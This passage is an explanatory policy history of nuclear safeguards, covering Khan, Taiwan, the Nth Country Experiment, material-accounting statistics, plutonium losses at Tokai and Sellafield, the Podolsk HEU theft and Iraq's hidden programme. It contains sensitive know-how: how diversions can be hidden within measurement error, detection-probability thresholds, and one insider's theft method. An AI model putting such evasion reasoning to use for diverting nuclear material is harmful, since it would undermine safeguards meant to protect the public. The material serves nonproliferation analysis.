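Listening to Veerman might not have stopped Khan. The reviewers could not tell whether he named Khan in his 1975 calls, and his detailed report came in September 1976, nine months too late for an arrest. The report could still have been useful, because Pakistan had yet to do most of its buying and the Dutch could have warned Britain and West Germany more than two years before the press did.

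### Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan's programme

A warning from inside worked much better in Taiwan. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the institute that ran Taiwan's secret weapons research, had been reporting to the CIA for several years when the agency moved him and his family to the United States in January 1988. President Chiang Ching-kuo died within days, and American officials took Chang's information to Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui, and demanded an end to the work. Taiwan shut down its research reactor, which Canada had supplied and which was of the same type as India's CIRUS, and gave up its work on separating plutonium. *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* (Albright and Stricker, 2018) reconstructs the episode in detail.

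The reactor had been under IAEA safeguards throughout. Washington had forced Taiwan to halt similar work in the 1970s, but the scientists had quietly resumed it. Chang added reliable evidence of what the government intended, and he gave it to people who could use it. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and reactor fuel, so it could hardly refuse Washington. Many people in Taiwan regard Chang as a traitor for what he did. Veerman, by contrast, took his suspicions to a company that stood to lose if they were true, and by the time he gave the details, Khan was in Pakistan, over which the Netherlands had little influence.

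### The Nth Country Experiment

Khan took knowledge of how to make weapons material. Governments also keep the design of the bomb itself secret, and in 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how effective that secrecy was. The laboratory hired physicists, three in all, with new doctorates and no weapons experience, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive from published sources alone. The "Nth country" was the next country to get the bomb, whichever it might be.

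The physicists chose the harder of two methods, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. They rejected the gun design used at Hiroshima, which fires one piece of uranium into another, because designing one looked too easy to prove much. They could not build anything, so when they wanted to run an experiment, they wrote down exactly what they would do, and the laboratory's weapons experts worked out the result and sent it back.

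By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a complete design on paper. The official summary is heavily censored, but *No Experience Necessary* (Stober 2003) reports that the participants later learned their bomb would probably have worked, with a yield comparable to the Hiroshima bomb's.

The result suggests that keeping the basic design secret will not delay a state with a few good physicists for long, so controls should concentrate on plutonium and HEU. It does not show that building a bomb is easy, because the team never had to cast plutonium or make explosive charges that fired within a millionth of a second of each other. Its experiments were imaginary, so none failed because of a bad weld, and specialists who already knew how bombs behave worked out the results.

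### Skills that drawings leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue the opposite in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down, such as riding a bicycle. American weapons designers told the two sociologists in interviews that computer models only approximate an explosion. Designers have to judge when to trust a model, and they learn to do so over years of working with older colleagues and from test results.

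MacKenzie and Spinardi also argue from history that designs are not enough, because two countries with inside knowledge of the American bomb still took years to build their own. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet it needed four years after the war to explode a copy. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Britain took until 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi also suggest that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the skill would fade, and nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented.

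The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because both countries had to build reactors and separate plutonium first, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb within months of having enough. A later American episode supports the argument better. In the 2000s the United States wanted to renew an old warhead and found that it could no longer make one of the materials, code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the makers had kept few records and that nearly all the experienced staff had left. The laboratories eventually managed to make it again, after delays and extra spending.

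If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, stolen documents are less useful than they seem, and experienced people are more useful. Controls should then focus mainly on training, recruitment and consultancy, including work such as that of the German centrifuge experts who later helped Iraq. Such controls are hard to write into law. Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that export licensing applies to selected goods and that knowledge in people's heads is much harder to control. He added that a general ban would also restrict useful research.

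Khan had several years' experience of centrifuge materials and access to papers, but he still wrote to former colleagues for details he lacked. Even with his help, Pakistan did not have weapon-grade uranium until the 1980s. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that such help is essential, since small teams in several countries have developed simple centrifuges largely by themselves. On that view, secrecy around Urenco's designs could have delayed Pakistan but not stopped it from getting the bomb. Khan's knowledge of Urenco's suppliers may have been as useful as the designs, because Pakistan could then identify the European firms that already made parts to the required standard.

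## Uranium and plutonium missing at Podolsk, Tokai and Sellafield

Unlike Khan's copying of centrifuge papers, a theft of plutonium or HEU should show up in the material accounts. This works reliably when inspectors can count the material as whole objects, such as complete fuel assemblies. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because staff can only measure them. Between 1988 and 2005, plants in Russia, Japan and Britain all lost track of plutonium or HEU for months or years. One loss was a theft that never appeared in the plant's accounts.

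### How the books balance

Staff measure whatever enters or leaves each accounting area, or material balance area. Usually once a year they also stop work, clean out the equipment and measure everything inside. The result goes into one equation:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount of material an area should hold minus the amount staff find there. If an area starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and ships 680 kg, it should hold 220 kg. If staff find 214 kg, the MUF is 6 kg. A negative MUF means they found more than expected.

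In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure needs an explanation. In a plant that handles loose material, the IAEA expects some MUF. Powder sticks to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure (hold-up), and a sample may not represent the whole tank. Random errors tend to cancel out over many measurements, but systematic errors add up because a scale that reads slightly high does so at every weighing.

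Statisticians combine the errors into a standard deviation, σ, which measures how far the MUF typically is from zero when nothing is missing. The IAEA expects σ to be 0.2% of the material handled for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for separating plutonium from spent fuel. Inspectors then choose an alarm threshold. The lower they set it, the fewer real losses they miss, but the more often they accuse honest operators.

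A diverter can exploit this by taking so little that the loss looks like measurement error, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF. Alternatively, he can empty some containers, leave the records unchanged and hope that inspectors measure only the others. Inspectors counter this with random sampling. To have a probability 1 − β of picking at least one of D emptied containers among N, they measure about N(1 − β^(1/D)) containers. If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, a diverter must empty four to get 8 kg, and inspectors must measure 44 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four.

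### A plant that handles eight tonnes a year

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan, whose opening the operator has repeatedly postponed, has a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. With an uncertainty of 1%, σ is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the errors follow the usual bell curve and staff balance the books once a year, the chance of an alarm is as follows:

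| Alarm threshold | Nothing missing | 8 kg missing | 80 kg missing | 263 kg missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 46% | 50% | 82% | over 99% |
| 132 kg | 5% | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| 240 kg | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 61% |

With the threshold at 132 kg, inspectors are hardly more likely to get an alarm when a bomb's worth is missing than when nothing is. Lowering the threshold to 8 kg would produce a false alarm in almost half of all years.

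The IAEA's outside advisers recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95%, with false alarms below 5%. Accounting at this plant reaches the 95% figure only for losses of at least 3.29σ, or 263 kg. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives 246 kg for a plant of this size, which is more than 30 significant quantities. To meet the same standard for a loss of 8 kg, the operator would have to cut σ to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium handled. The IAEA instead adopted a weaker goal based on what existing instruments could detect.

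Calculating the material balance more often makes a sudden theft easier to detect. About 160 kg would pass through the plant in a week, so a 1% error would be 1.6 kg and a loss of 8 kg would be detectable. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed weekly balances in 1990, but Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full inventory of a large plant itself takes about a week. The operator therefore has to estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. One instrument system for this at Rokkasho has an uncertainty of 6%. A patient diverter could also take 160 g a week, which is well within the weekly error. Random weekly errors would partly cancel over the year and make such a loss easier to detect, but systematic errors would add up to the same 80 kg.

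### Two shortfalls at Tokai

In October 1988 Japan opened a plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, to make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder. Technicians worked through gloves fixed into the walls of sealed cabinets, called glove boxes, and powder began to collect inside. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reports that the designers had allowed for about 1.5 kg in each of the 17 glove boxes. Inspectors found about 20 kg of this trapped material, known as hold-up, in 1990. By May 1994 there was about 70 kg, more than half of it in three boxes.

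The operator and the Los Alamos laboratory had developed an instrument to measure the plutonium without opening the boxes, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or more than 10 kg on 70 kg. The missing plutonium was probably all in the boxes, but the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. It asked the operator to cut the boxes open, and the operator resisted. The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington campaign group, made the dispute public on 9 May 1994. A Japanese foreign ministry spokesman insisted that the plutonium was not missing, and even Japanese critics of nuclear power doubted that any had left the plant.

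The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million replacing the old boxes. In November 1996 it announced that the discrepancy was below 10 kg. That was eight years after the build-up began and two and a half years after the disclosure, whereas the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month. In June 1994, while the discrepancy was still unresolved, North Korea was resisting inspectors' questions about its own plutonium and cited Tokai as proof of the IAEA's partiality, in a statement that the agency circulated.

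Similarly, when a plutonium fuel plant at Cadarache, France, closed in 2004, its operator estimated that 8 kg of plutonium remained in the glove boxes. By October 2009 workers had recovered 22 kg and expected the total to reach as much as 39 kg.

The older reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger shortfall. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel rod, so specialists calculate it from the fuel's history in the reactor. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that since 1977 the plant had recovered 206 kg less than those calculations predicted, almost 3% of the total. In April it reduced the figure to 59 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The science ministry attributed the difference to liquid waste (106 kg), radioactive decay (29 kg) and the metal tubes that had held the fuel (12 kg).

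The remaining 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, but only about 0.8% of the plutonium processed, which is less than the error the IAEA treats as normal for such plants. The operator could therefore meet the accepted standard and still be unable to show where enough plutonium for seven bombs was, or whether it had ever existed.

The IAEA had known of a problem for years. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency won agreement in 1996 to sample the waste tanks and told Japan in 1998 that its results differed from the operator's. It remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues question how the ministry could be so exact about plutonium in waste. Their doubt is reasonable, since the IAEA's expected error for a separate waste store is 25%, or about 26 kg on 106 kg. An operator could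 also hide a diversion by overstating how much plutonium went into the tanks, which can bring the MUF back to zero.

### The leak at THORP

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid and weighed the solution in a suspended tank to measure how much plutonium had arrived. A pipe connection to this tank broke in or before August 2004. By the time the operator found the leak on 20 April 2005, 83,000 litres had run onto the floor of a sealed cell. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, say the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, while Kuperman and colleagues give 19 tonnes and 190 kg. Both figures amount to at least 20 significant quantities of plutonium. The liquid was too radioactive for anyone to approach, but none escaped from the cell, and the operator pumped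 it back.

THORP had instruments for finding leaks within days, but the float in the relevant gauge had stuck. The gauge had also shown a "low" alarm 85% of the time since 2000, so staff had learned to ignore it. They were supposed to sample the liquid in the sump, a collecting pit in the cell floor, every three months, but between November 2003 and April 2005 they did so only once, in August 2004. That sample contained 50 g of uranium per litre, a clear sign of a leak, but the teams were confused about who should review the results.

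The company's safeguards department noticed in March 2005 that THORP was receiving less material than the power stations had supposedly shipped. More than a month passed between the first clear signals and the shutdown, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Euratom, the European body that inspected the plant, could see the operator's accounts but had not raised the alarm. In 2001 the company and Euratom had jointly told an IAEA conference that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at THORP. The plant stayed closed until January 2007, and a court fined the operator £500,000.

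Accounting caught a fault that the plant's sensors and sampling had missed, but only after a very large loss. It was slow because the final figures for a batch of fuel could take more than a month to calculate.

### Whether seals and cameras make up the difference

Critics conclude from such figures that the IAEA cannot meet its own goal for safeguarding large plutonium plants. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, calculates that a state could remove a significant quantity undetected from a large reprocessing plant in about a month, and from a pilot plant in a year. Kuperman and colleagues want governments to stop building such plants until inspectors can meet the goal.

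Defenders of the system reply that inspectors do not rely on accounting alone. Seals show whether someone has opened a tank, cameras record movements of spent fuel, and radiation detectors cover openings in the thick walls. Process monitoring tracks levels and flows, so an unexpected transfer between tanks should show up at once. These devices are meant to detect the actions a diverter must take, such as rerouting a pipe or carrying out a container, so they do not have to distinguish 8 kg in 8,000. Shirley Johnson, who led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, acknowledged the 80 kg uncertainty and said it was why extra measures were required, including random short-notice inspections.

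The reply weakens Cochran's conclusion, because his calculation covers only accounting and a diverter would also have to evade the cameras. Nor did anyone find evidence that plutonium had left Tokai or THORP. But a reprocessing plant has too many pipes and valves for cameras and seals to cover them all, and at THORP the sensors failed for eight months without anyone trying to defeat them. The IAEA also accepts that a broken seal or a blank recording doesn't prove a theft, and that inspectors must then measure the material to settle the matter. At Rokkasho, that measurement would still be subject to the 80 kg error. The extra measures make diversion riskier, but nobody can calculate by how much, so the agency cannot show that they restore the 90 to 95% chance of detection its advisers recommended.

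### Smirnov's theft at Podolsk

A thief inside a plant can succeed with much smaller amounts. Leonid Smirnov was a chemical engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow, where he weighed HEU and issued it to research teams. He had worked there for more than 25 years when inflation destroyed the value of his salary in 1992. In Frontline's interview *Yuri Smirnov*, which uses both first names for him, he recalls reading a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium and deciding to do the same.

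Luch allowed for "irretrievable losses" of about 3% in processing. Smirnov found that if he worked neatly and recovered the spills, he lost less than that and could take about 1% for himself. While colleagues were out smoking, he filled a small vial with uranium powder, wiped it clean and put it in his pocket. Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* counts 25 to 30 such thefts. The exits had no radiation detectors and nobody searched his bag. He kept the powder in a jar on his balcony, and by September he had 1,538 grams of uranium enriched to about 90%.

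At Podolsk, one man hid his theft within the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF), which was easier because he kept the records himself. He took about an eighteenth of a significant quantity, so accounting to the IAEA's threshold would also have missed it. Camp recommends that plants set much lower thresholds for detecting theft than the IAEA sets for detecting diversion by states.

Smirnov had no buyer, and on 9 October 1992 he set out for Moscow to look for one. He hoped to make at most $500, enough for a refrigerator and a stove. At Podolsk station he stopped to greet some neighbours, whom the police wanted for stealing batteries from their factory. The police arrested the whole group, searched Smirnov's bag and found the uranium. *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives a different version, in which the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. In both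 versions, the police did not know that any uranium was missing. The court gave Smirnov three years' probation.

### Securing material after the Soviet collapse

Potter and Sokova (2002) treat the Luch theft as the first significant case of nuclear trafficking from the former Soviet Union. By the end of 1994, police and security services had recovered weapons-usable material that appeared to come from the former Soviet Union in at least six more cases. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* reports that two naval servicemen took 1.8 kg of HEU from a base at Andreeva Guba, in Russia's far north. In December 1994, police in Prague seized 2.7 kg of HEU.

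Soviet plants relied on armed guards, closed cities and fear of the security police more than on exact inventories. This approach depended on staff having few contacts abroad and a secure living. After 1991, borders opened, prices soared, and some guards went unpaid for months.

In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of HEU out of a poorly protected store in Kazakhstan. It also paid for fences, radiation detectors at the gates, stronger vaults and computerised accounts at Russian sites, until Russia ended most of this cooperation in late 2014. Detectors at Luch's gates might have caught Smirnov, although HEU gives off little radiation and lead blocks much of it. The programme could not establish how much material had already disappeared, because many plants had no reliable figure for their opening stock, and without one the MUF equation cannot reveal past losses. Police in Georgia seized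 small amounts of HEU in 2003, 2006 and 2010, and investigators have not publicly established who took it or which plant it came from.

### Watching the staff

Personnel reliability programmes are meant to detect someone like Smirnov before he acts. Since the 1960s, the US Defense Department has run one for people who handle nuclear weapons. The Energy Department's equivalent, the Human Reliability Program, covers staff with access to weapons or large amounts of weapon-usable material. Candidates need a security clearance, for which investigators check their criminal record, finances and foreign contacts. Staff also undergo medical and psychological assessments, a yearly review by supervisors, and random drug and alcohol tests.

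Between these checks, the programmes depend on reporting. Staff must disclose certain medical conditions and medicines, and colleagues must report signs such as heavy drinking, sudden debt or threats. A supervisor who has doubts can remove someone from sensitive duty at once, without proof of wrongdoing, while doctors and security officials investigate. The two-person rule bans working alone and requires each of the pair to know enough to recognise a forbidden act. Smirnov worked alone, and a competent partner would have made his method very difficult unless the partner joined in.

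The programmes do remove people. In the late 1970s the US military disqualified about 5,000 of nearly 120,000 people a year, with drug and alcohol abuse among the main reasons. This shows that supervisors used their powers, but not how many dangerous people they missed or thefts they prevented. Thefts are too rare to test the programmes' effect directly, and no country leaves some of its weapons staff unvetted for comparison.

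Because insider theft is rare, checks on staff also produce many false alarms, as accounting does. If one employee in 10,000 planned a theft, a check that caught 90% of thieves but wrongly flagged 5% of honest people would flag about 500 innocent staff and probably the one thief. Supervisors would have good reason to discount warnings, and staff who expect a suspension to damage their careers have reason to hide problems. A 2014 Pentagon review criticised inspections for pushing the military programme towards faultless medical paperwork and away from commanders' judgement of their own people.

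Known failures suggest that colleagues' reports are the weakest part. In 2016 the US Air Force discovered a group of airmen using LSD at a Wyoming base whose troops guard nuclear missiles, and it disciplined 14 of them. The Associated Press reported that one airman's slip on social media led investigators to the group. The military had stopped routine LSD testing ten years earlier.

Nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan concluded in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that insiders had committed or assisted every theft of HEU or plutonium whose circumstances were known. They warned managers not to assume that background checks would solve the problem. In August 2014, someone at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium drained the oil from a turbine, wrecking it and keeping the reactor shut for months. Investigators suspected an insider but have never publicly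 identified one.

Jonathan Toebbe, an American naval engineer with a high-level clearance, tried to sell submarine reactor designs to a foreign government in 2020. His colleagues had not reported him. The FBI learned of the offer because the foreign government handed over his letter, and arrested him in October 2021.

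## Iraq before and after the 1991 war

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, declared its nuclear research centre and let IAEA inspectors count the material there. From 1981 it also ran a secret programme to enrich uranium and build a bomb. Davis and Kay, who took part in the inspections that uncovered the programme, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Most of its uranium never entered the accounts, so it left no gap in them as the missing plutonium had at Tokai and Sellafield. Other governments learned how big the programme was only after the 1991 war had wrecked it.

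### Four locations at Tuwaitha

Iraq's declared nuclear centre was at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. Inspectors came twice a year and could enter four places: two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* by Thorne (1992), who later led one of the inspection teams. *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, describes hundreds of buildings behind an earth bank more than 30 metres high. Every part of the weapons programme began there. By the spring of 1988, Iraqi scientists were enriching uranium in one building that inspectors did not visit.

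Iraq did secret work even in the buildings that inspectors visited. Because the visits fell in April and November, staff could use the rooms for other work in between. They separated about six grams of plutonium from fuel irradiated in the Soviet-built reactor. Half came from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards, and half came from uranium that staff had put into a dummy fuel bundle meant only for display. Six grams is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, so it had no military value, but separating it gave the chemists practice.

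The main enrichment plant was at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad, which no inspector had ever visited. A Yugoslav company constructed the buildings under a 1987 contract. Iraq buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used. It left out the rows of fences and air defences that mark a sensitive site, since the whole surrounding area was closed to civilians. Under the 180-day rule on reporting new plants, Iraq had no safeguards obligation to report Tarmiya during the first two years of construction. Iraq built a twin plant at Ash Sharqat from the same plans, without foreigners, so that one might survive if an enemy found the other.

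### Why Iraq chose an abandoned method

In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a reactor France was building at Tuwaitha, because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium. Iraq then turned to uranium enrichment. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the enrichment programme, told inspectors that the programme could not have gone ahead without the attack. He had an interest in blaming Israel, and his colleagues had been studying enrichment before the raid, but the leadership decided to pursue it after the raid.

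The Iraqis ranked electromagnetic separation first. In this method, a machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field, which bends their paths into circles. At a given voltage, the radius of the circle grows with the square root of the atom's mass, so uranium-238 follows a circle √(238/235), or 1.0064, times as wide as uranium-235 does. In Iraq's largest machines, which had a radius of 1.2 metres, the two beams would land about 15 mm apart after half a turn, and separate pockets would catch them.

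One pass through an electromagnetic separator separates uranium isotopes far better than one pass through a centrifuge, but the separator's beam carries very little material. At Iraq's design current of 150 milliamps, a beam running non-stop for a year delivers about 12 kg of natural uranium, which contains about 80 grams of uranium-235. The United States used such machines, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then switched to gaseous diffusion and published much of the calutron technology.

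That publication was one reason the method attracted Iraq. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, lists others from Iraq's 1981 evaluation. The main equipment and the software were not on international export control lists. Iraqi workshops could make prototypes, nothing had to spin at high speed, and a breakdown in one machine did not stop the rest. The evaluation also listed drawbacks: the method was expensive, needed a lot of labour and wasted uranium. Iraq had oil money and cheap hydroelectric power, so it could afford a method that a power company would have rejected.

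Iraq disguised the purpose of its foreign purchases. Its state electricity company ordered iron magnet cores from a European foundry as rough castings, and Iraqi factories machined them into poles 4.5 metres across. Outside experts had dismissed electromagnetic enrichment as obsolete, so intelligence agencies were not looking for such purchases. Davis and Kay consider this a major intelligence error by independent experts and the IAEA as well as governments. They add that Washington's tilt towards Iraq in its war with Iran may have made concealment easier.

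Iraq's approach kept the program secret but slowed it down. Iraq planned to install 70 large separators at Tarmiya, each with four beams, and 20 smaller ones to finish the enrichment. If every beam had met its design current and run 55% of the time, the plant would have collected about 12 kg of uranium-235 a year, half a significant quantity. By January 1991 Iraq had installed only eight of the large separators. In their best month they made 150 grams of uranium enriched to about 4%, roughly a twentieth of the planned output.

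Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Albright, who studied monthly production reports that inspectors had seized, agrees that similar dates were the earliest possible but thinks breakdowns would have added at least a year or two. His estimate is better founded, because the early estimates relied on design figures and on what Jaffar told inspectors.

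### The German centrifuge experts

In 1981 the Iraqis thought centrifuges were too difficult. A rival group began working on them in August 1987 at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of Baghdad. It started with an American design from the open literature but could not get the centrifuge up to speed. The engineers discovered that its parts were out of balance only after buying a German balancing machine.

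In the spring of 1988 Iraq approached H+H Metalform, a German company that was already helping it make missiles. The firm put Iraq in touch with centrifuge specialists and helped it obtain machine tools and parts. That August its staff brought Bruno Stemmler and Walter Busse to Baghdad. Stemmler worked at MAN Technology in Munich, which had developed centrifuges in the 1960s and 1970s, and Busse had worked there previously. They gave the Iraqis two secret assembly drawings. Stemmler later supplied many component drawings, about 70 classified reports, centrifuge parts, and data on production and suppliers. Much of this material described early Urenco machines, so the consortium's technology had leaked for a second time.

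A third German, Karl Heinz Schaab, joined in 1989. He supplied about 90 secret reports, as well as carbon-fibre tubes for rotors, and helped the Iraqis make and test their own. They valued him because, unlike the other foreigners, he was skilled with his hands. Their preference supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that drawings leave out much of what an engineer needs. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

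Iraq also sent about 20 people on courses at Interatom, the German company that assembled centrifuges into working groups for Urenco. The courses covered vacuum equipment, welding and maraging steel, all of which have ordinary industrial uses. The Iraqis later told inspectors that between lessons they had slipped into classified areas and copied the layout of the pipes and valves. Interatom did not know about this, but it cancelled a second round of courses planned for 1990 because the West German government had grown suspicious.

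Export controls also had some effect. Iraq ordered parts for 50 trial centrifuges from European firms, and tighter licensing stopped some of them. But enough arrived to keep the research going, and by 1990 Iraq had several reliable designs. It planned to have 1,000 centrifuges running in 1994, making 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. The control lists did not cover the equipment for electromagnetic separation, but they already covered maraging steel, carbon-fibre rotors and the machines that shape rotor tubes. Iraq got these through middlemen, so the failure with centrifuges was in enforcement. One welding machine came with a special fitting to hold rotor tubes, and the inspectors concluded that the middlemen must have known what it was for.

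### How the inspectors found the programme

The war stopped the programme before anyone outside Iraq understood it. American planners had marked Tarmiya as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. Early in the bombing, a plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya's largest building, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. Heavy raids destroyed Tarmiya and its twin at Ash Sharqat, though the planners still did not know what the plants were for.

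On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council passed resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare all its weapons-usable material and related plants, and inspectors could go anywhere at any time. Iraq's declaration of 27 April was false. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a set of extracts from the agency's reports compiled by the Federation of American Scientists, shows that Iraq listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium ore plant. Iraq omitted Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, the centrifuge sites and Al Atheer, where it intended to develop and make the bomb.

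The first inspectors arrived in mid-May. They found most of the safeguarded reactor fuel, some of it in pits on farmland where the Iraqis had moved it during the bombing. Iraq said the plant at Tarmiya had been a transformer factory. The inspectors photographed rows of identical electrical cabinets there and noted that the power supply was far too large for such a factory, but they could not tell what the plant was for.

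The answer came from intelligence. While the team was in the country, an Iraqi fled abroad and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. Americans who had worked on the calutrons of the Second World War then studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. The defector had named the process and the reconnaissance photographs showed where the equipment was, but inspectors still had to see it for themselves.

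Inspectors tried to enter a military camp at Abu Ghraib on 23 June. Guards kept them out for three days, and by then the camp was empty. On 28 June the inspectors arrived without notice at another camp, at Fallujah. The guards again kept them out of the compound but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove round and photographed the convoy. Iraqi security men fired shots and searched them but did not get the film. The pictures showed Iraq hiding equipment it had not declared. Under the threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq handed over a new declaration on 7 July, admitting to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

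Physical traces supported the same conclusion. That summer inspectors wiped dust from surfaces and sent it to laboratories, which found uranium whose isotopes matched none of Iraq's declared material (*Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections*, IAEA Bulletin, 2002). Some of it contained almost no uranium-235. Centrifuge and diffusion plants leave a significant amount in their waste because removing the rest is not worth the effort, but an electromagnetic machine removes nearly all of it in a single pass. No country was then known to be using this method, so the dust was strong evidence that Iraq was using it.

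Iraq still denied that it had worked on a weapon. Acting on intelligence, inspectors raided two buildings in Baghdad on 23 and 24 September. Iraqi officials took back most of the first day's papers for six hours and removed the weapons group's reports, but they missed some of them. On the second day they refused to let the team leave with the documents and held it in a car park for four days. The inspectors kept copies, including one of a progress report on a bomb's neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction at the right instant. In October Iraq admitted to weapons research and to the purpose of Al Atheer.

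Iraq hid nuclear documents, materials and plans through four years of the most intrusive inspections the IAEA had ever carried out, even though the inspectors had unlimited access. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq had to assume that he would talk, so it gave the IAEA more than 500,000 pages of documents, 17 tonnes of maraging steel and enough carbon fibre for over 1,000 centrifuges. It blamed Kamel for the concealment. The documents revealed much more about the centrifuges and the bomb design, as well as a 1990 plan to use safeguarded reactor fuel for a weapon.

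### Whether the IAEA could have looked

IAEA officials have argued that the agency did the job governments gave it. In PNNL's *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, a veteran of the Iraq inspections says that safeguards in the 1980s rested on governments' shared assumption that a state that signed the NPT would keep its word. He says that only new rights of access could have changed the outcome.

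Critics reply that the agency already had the right to call for a special inspection at an undeclared site but had never used it. Davis and Kay confirm this, but they also found no record of any government asking for such an inspection in Iraq or offering evidence to justify one. The agency's directors made matters worse with a policy of refusing to work with intelligence services. The veteran concedes that published sources in the late 1980s gave clear signs of Iraq's interest in centrifuges, and that nobody at the agency was reading them.

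The critics are right about the centrifuges. Iraq was seeking centrifuge equipment across Europe, several governments knew something about it, and pointed questions from the IAEA in 1989 might have slowed the work. Their case is weaker for electromagnetic separation, the larger effort, which left few traces abroad. The IAEA has to specify a location when it requests a special inspection, and until 1991 nobody had a reason to suggest the electromagnetic separation site at Tarmiya.

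### Reading a cotton cloth

The agency made environmental sampling a regular inspection tool in 1996. An inspector wipes a surface with a 10 cm square cotton cloth from a kit packed in a clean room to keep it free of uranium. The agency sends several cloths from the same spot to different laboratories, along with blank and deliberately contaminated cloths that it does not identify.

The laboratories can dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average mix of isotopes (bulk analysis), or they can examine single specks of dust about a thousandth of a millimetre across (particle analysis). Particle analysis is more likely to detect a small amount of enriched uranium. If a cloth holds 999 specks of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 90%, the average is about 0.8% uranium-235, barely above the natural 0.7%, but measuring each speck separately reveals the enriched one. An instrument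 knocks charged atoms off each speck and counts those of uranium-235 and uranium-238.

The amount of americium in a plutonium speck also shows how long ago the plutonium was last purified. Purification removes americium, which then slowly builds up again as one plutonium isotope decays.

Dust is very hard to clean up completely, which makes sampling a good check on buildings that inspectors can enter. Traces in soil or river water away from a plant are much more dilute. A speck may also have come in on second-hand equipment or someone's shoes, so analysts have to rule out contamination before they accuse anyone.

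### Wider access and a longer list

In 1992 the IAEA's Board reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections and asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The larger change was the Additional Protocol of 1997. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), it gives the agency more information and wider access. A state that accepts the protocol must describe every building on a nuclear site. It must also report its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and its research on the fuel cycle, even if that research involves no nuclear material.

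Inspectors may then visit any place on a declared site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They may also ask to take samples elsewhere in the country. The state may shield commercial or military secrets during a visit. If it cannot admit inspectors to an undeclared place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means.

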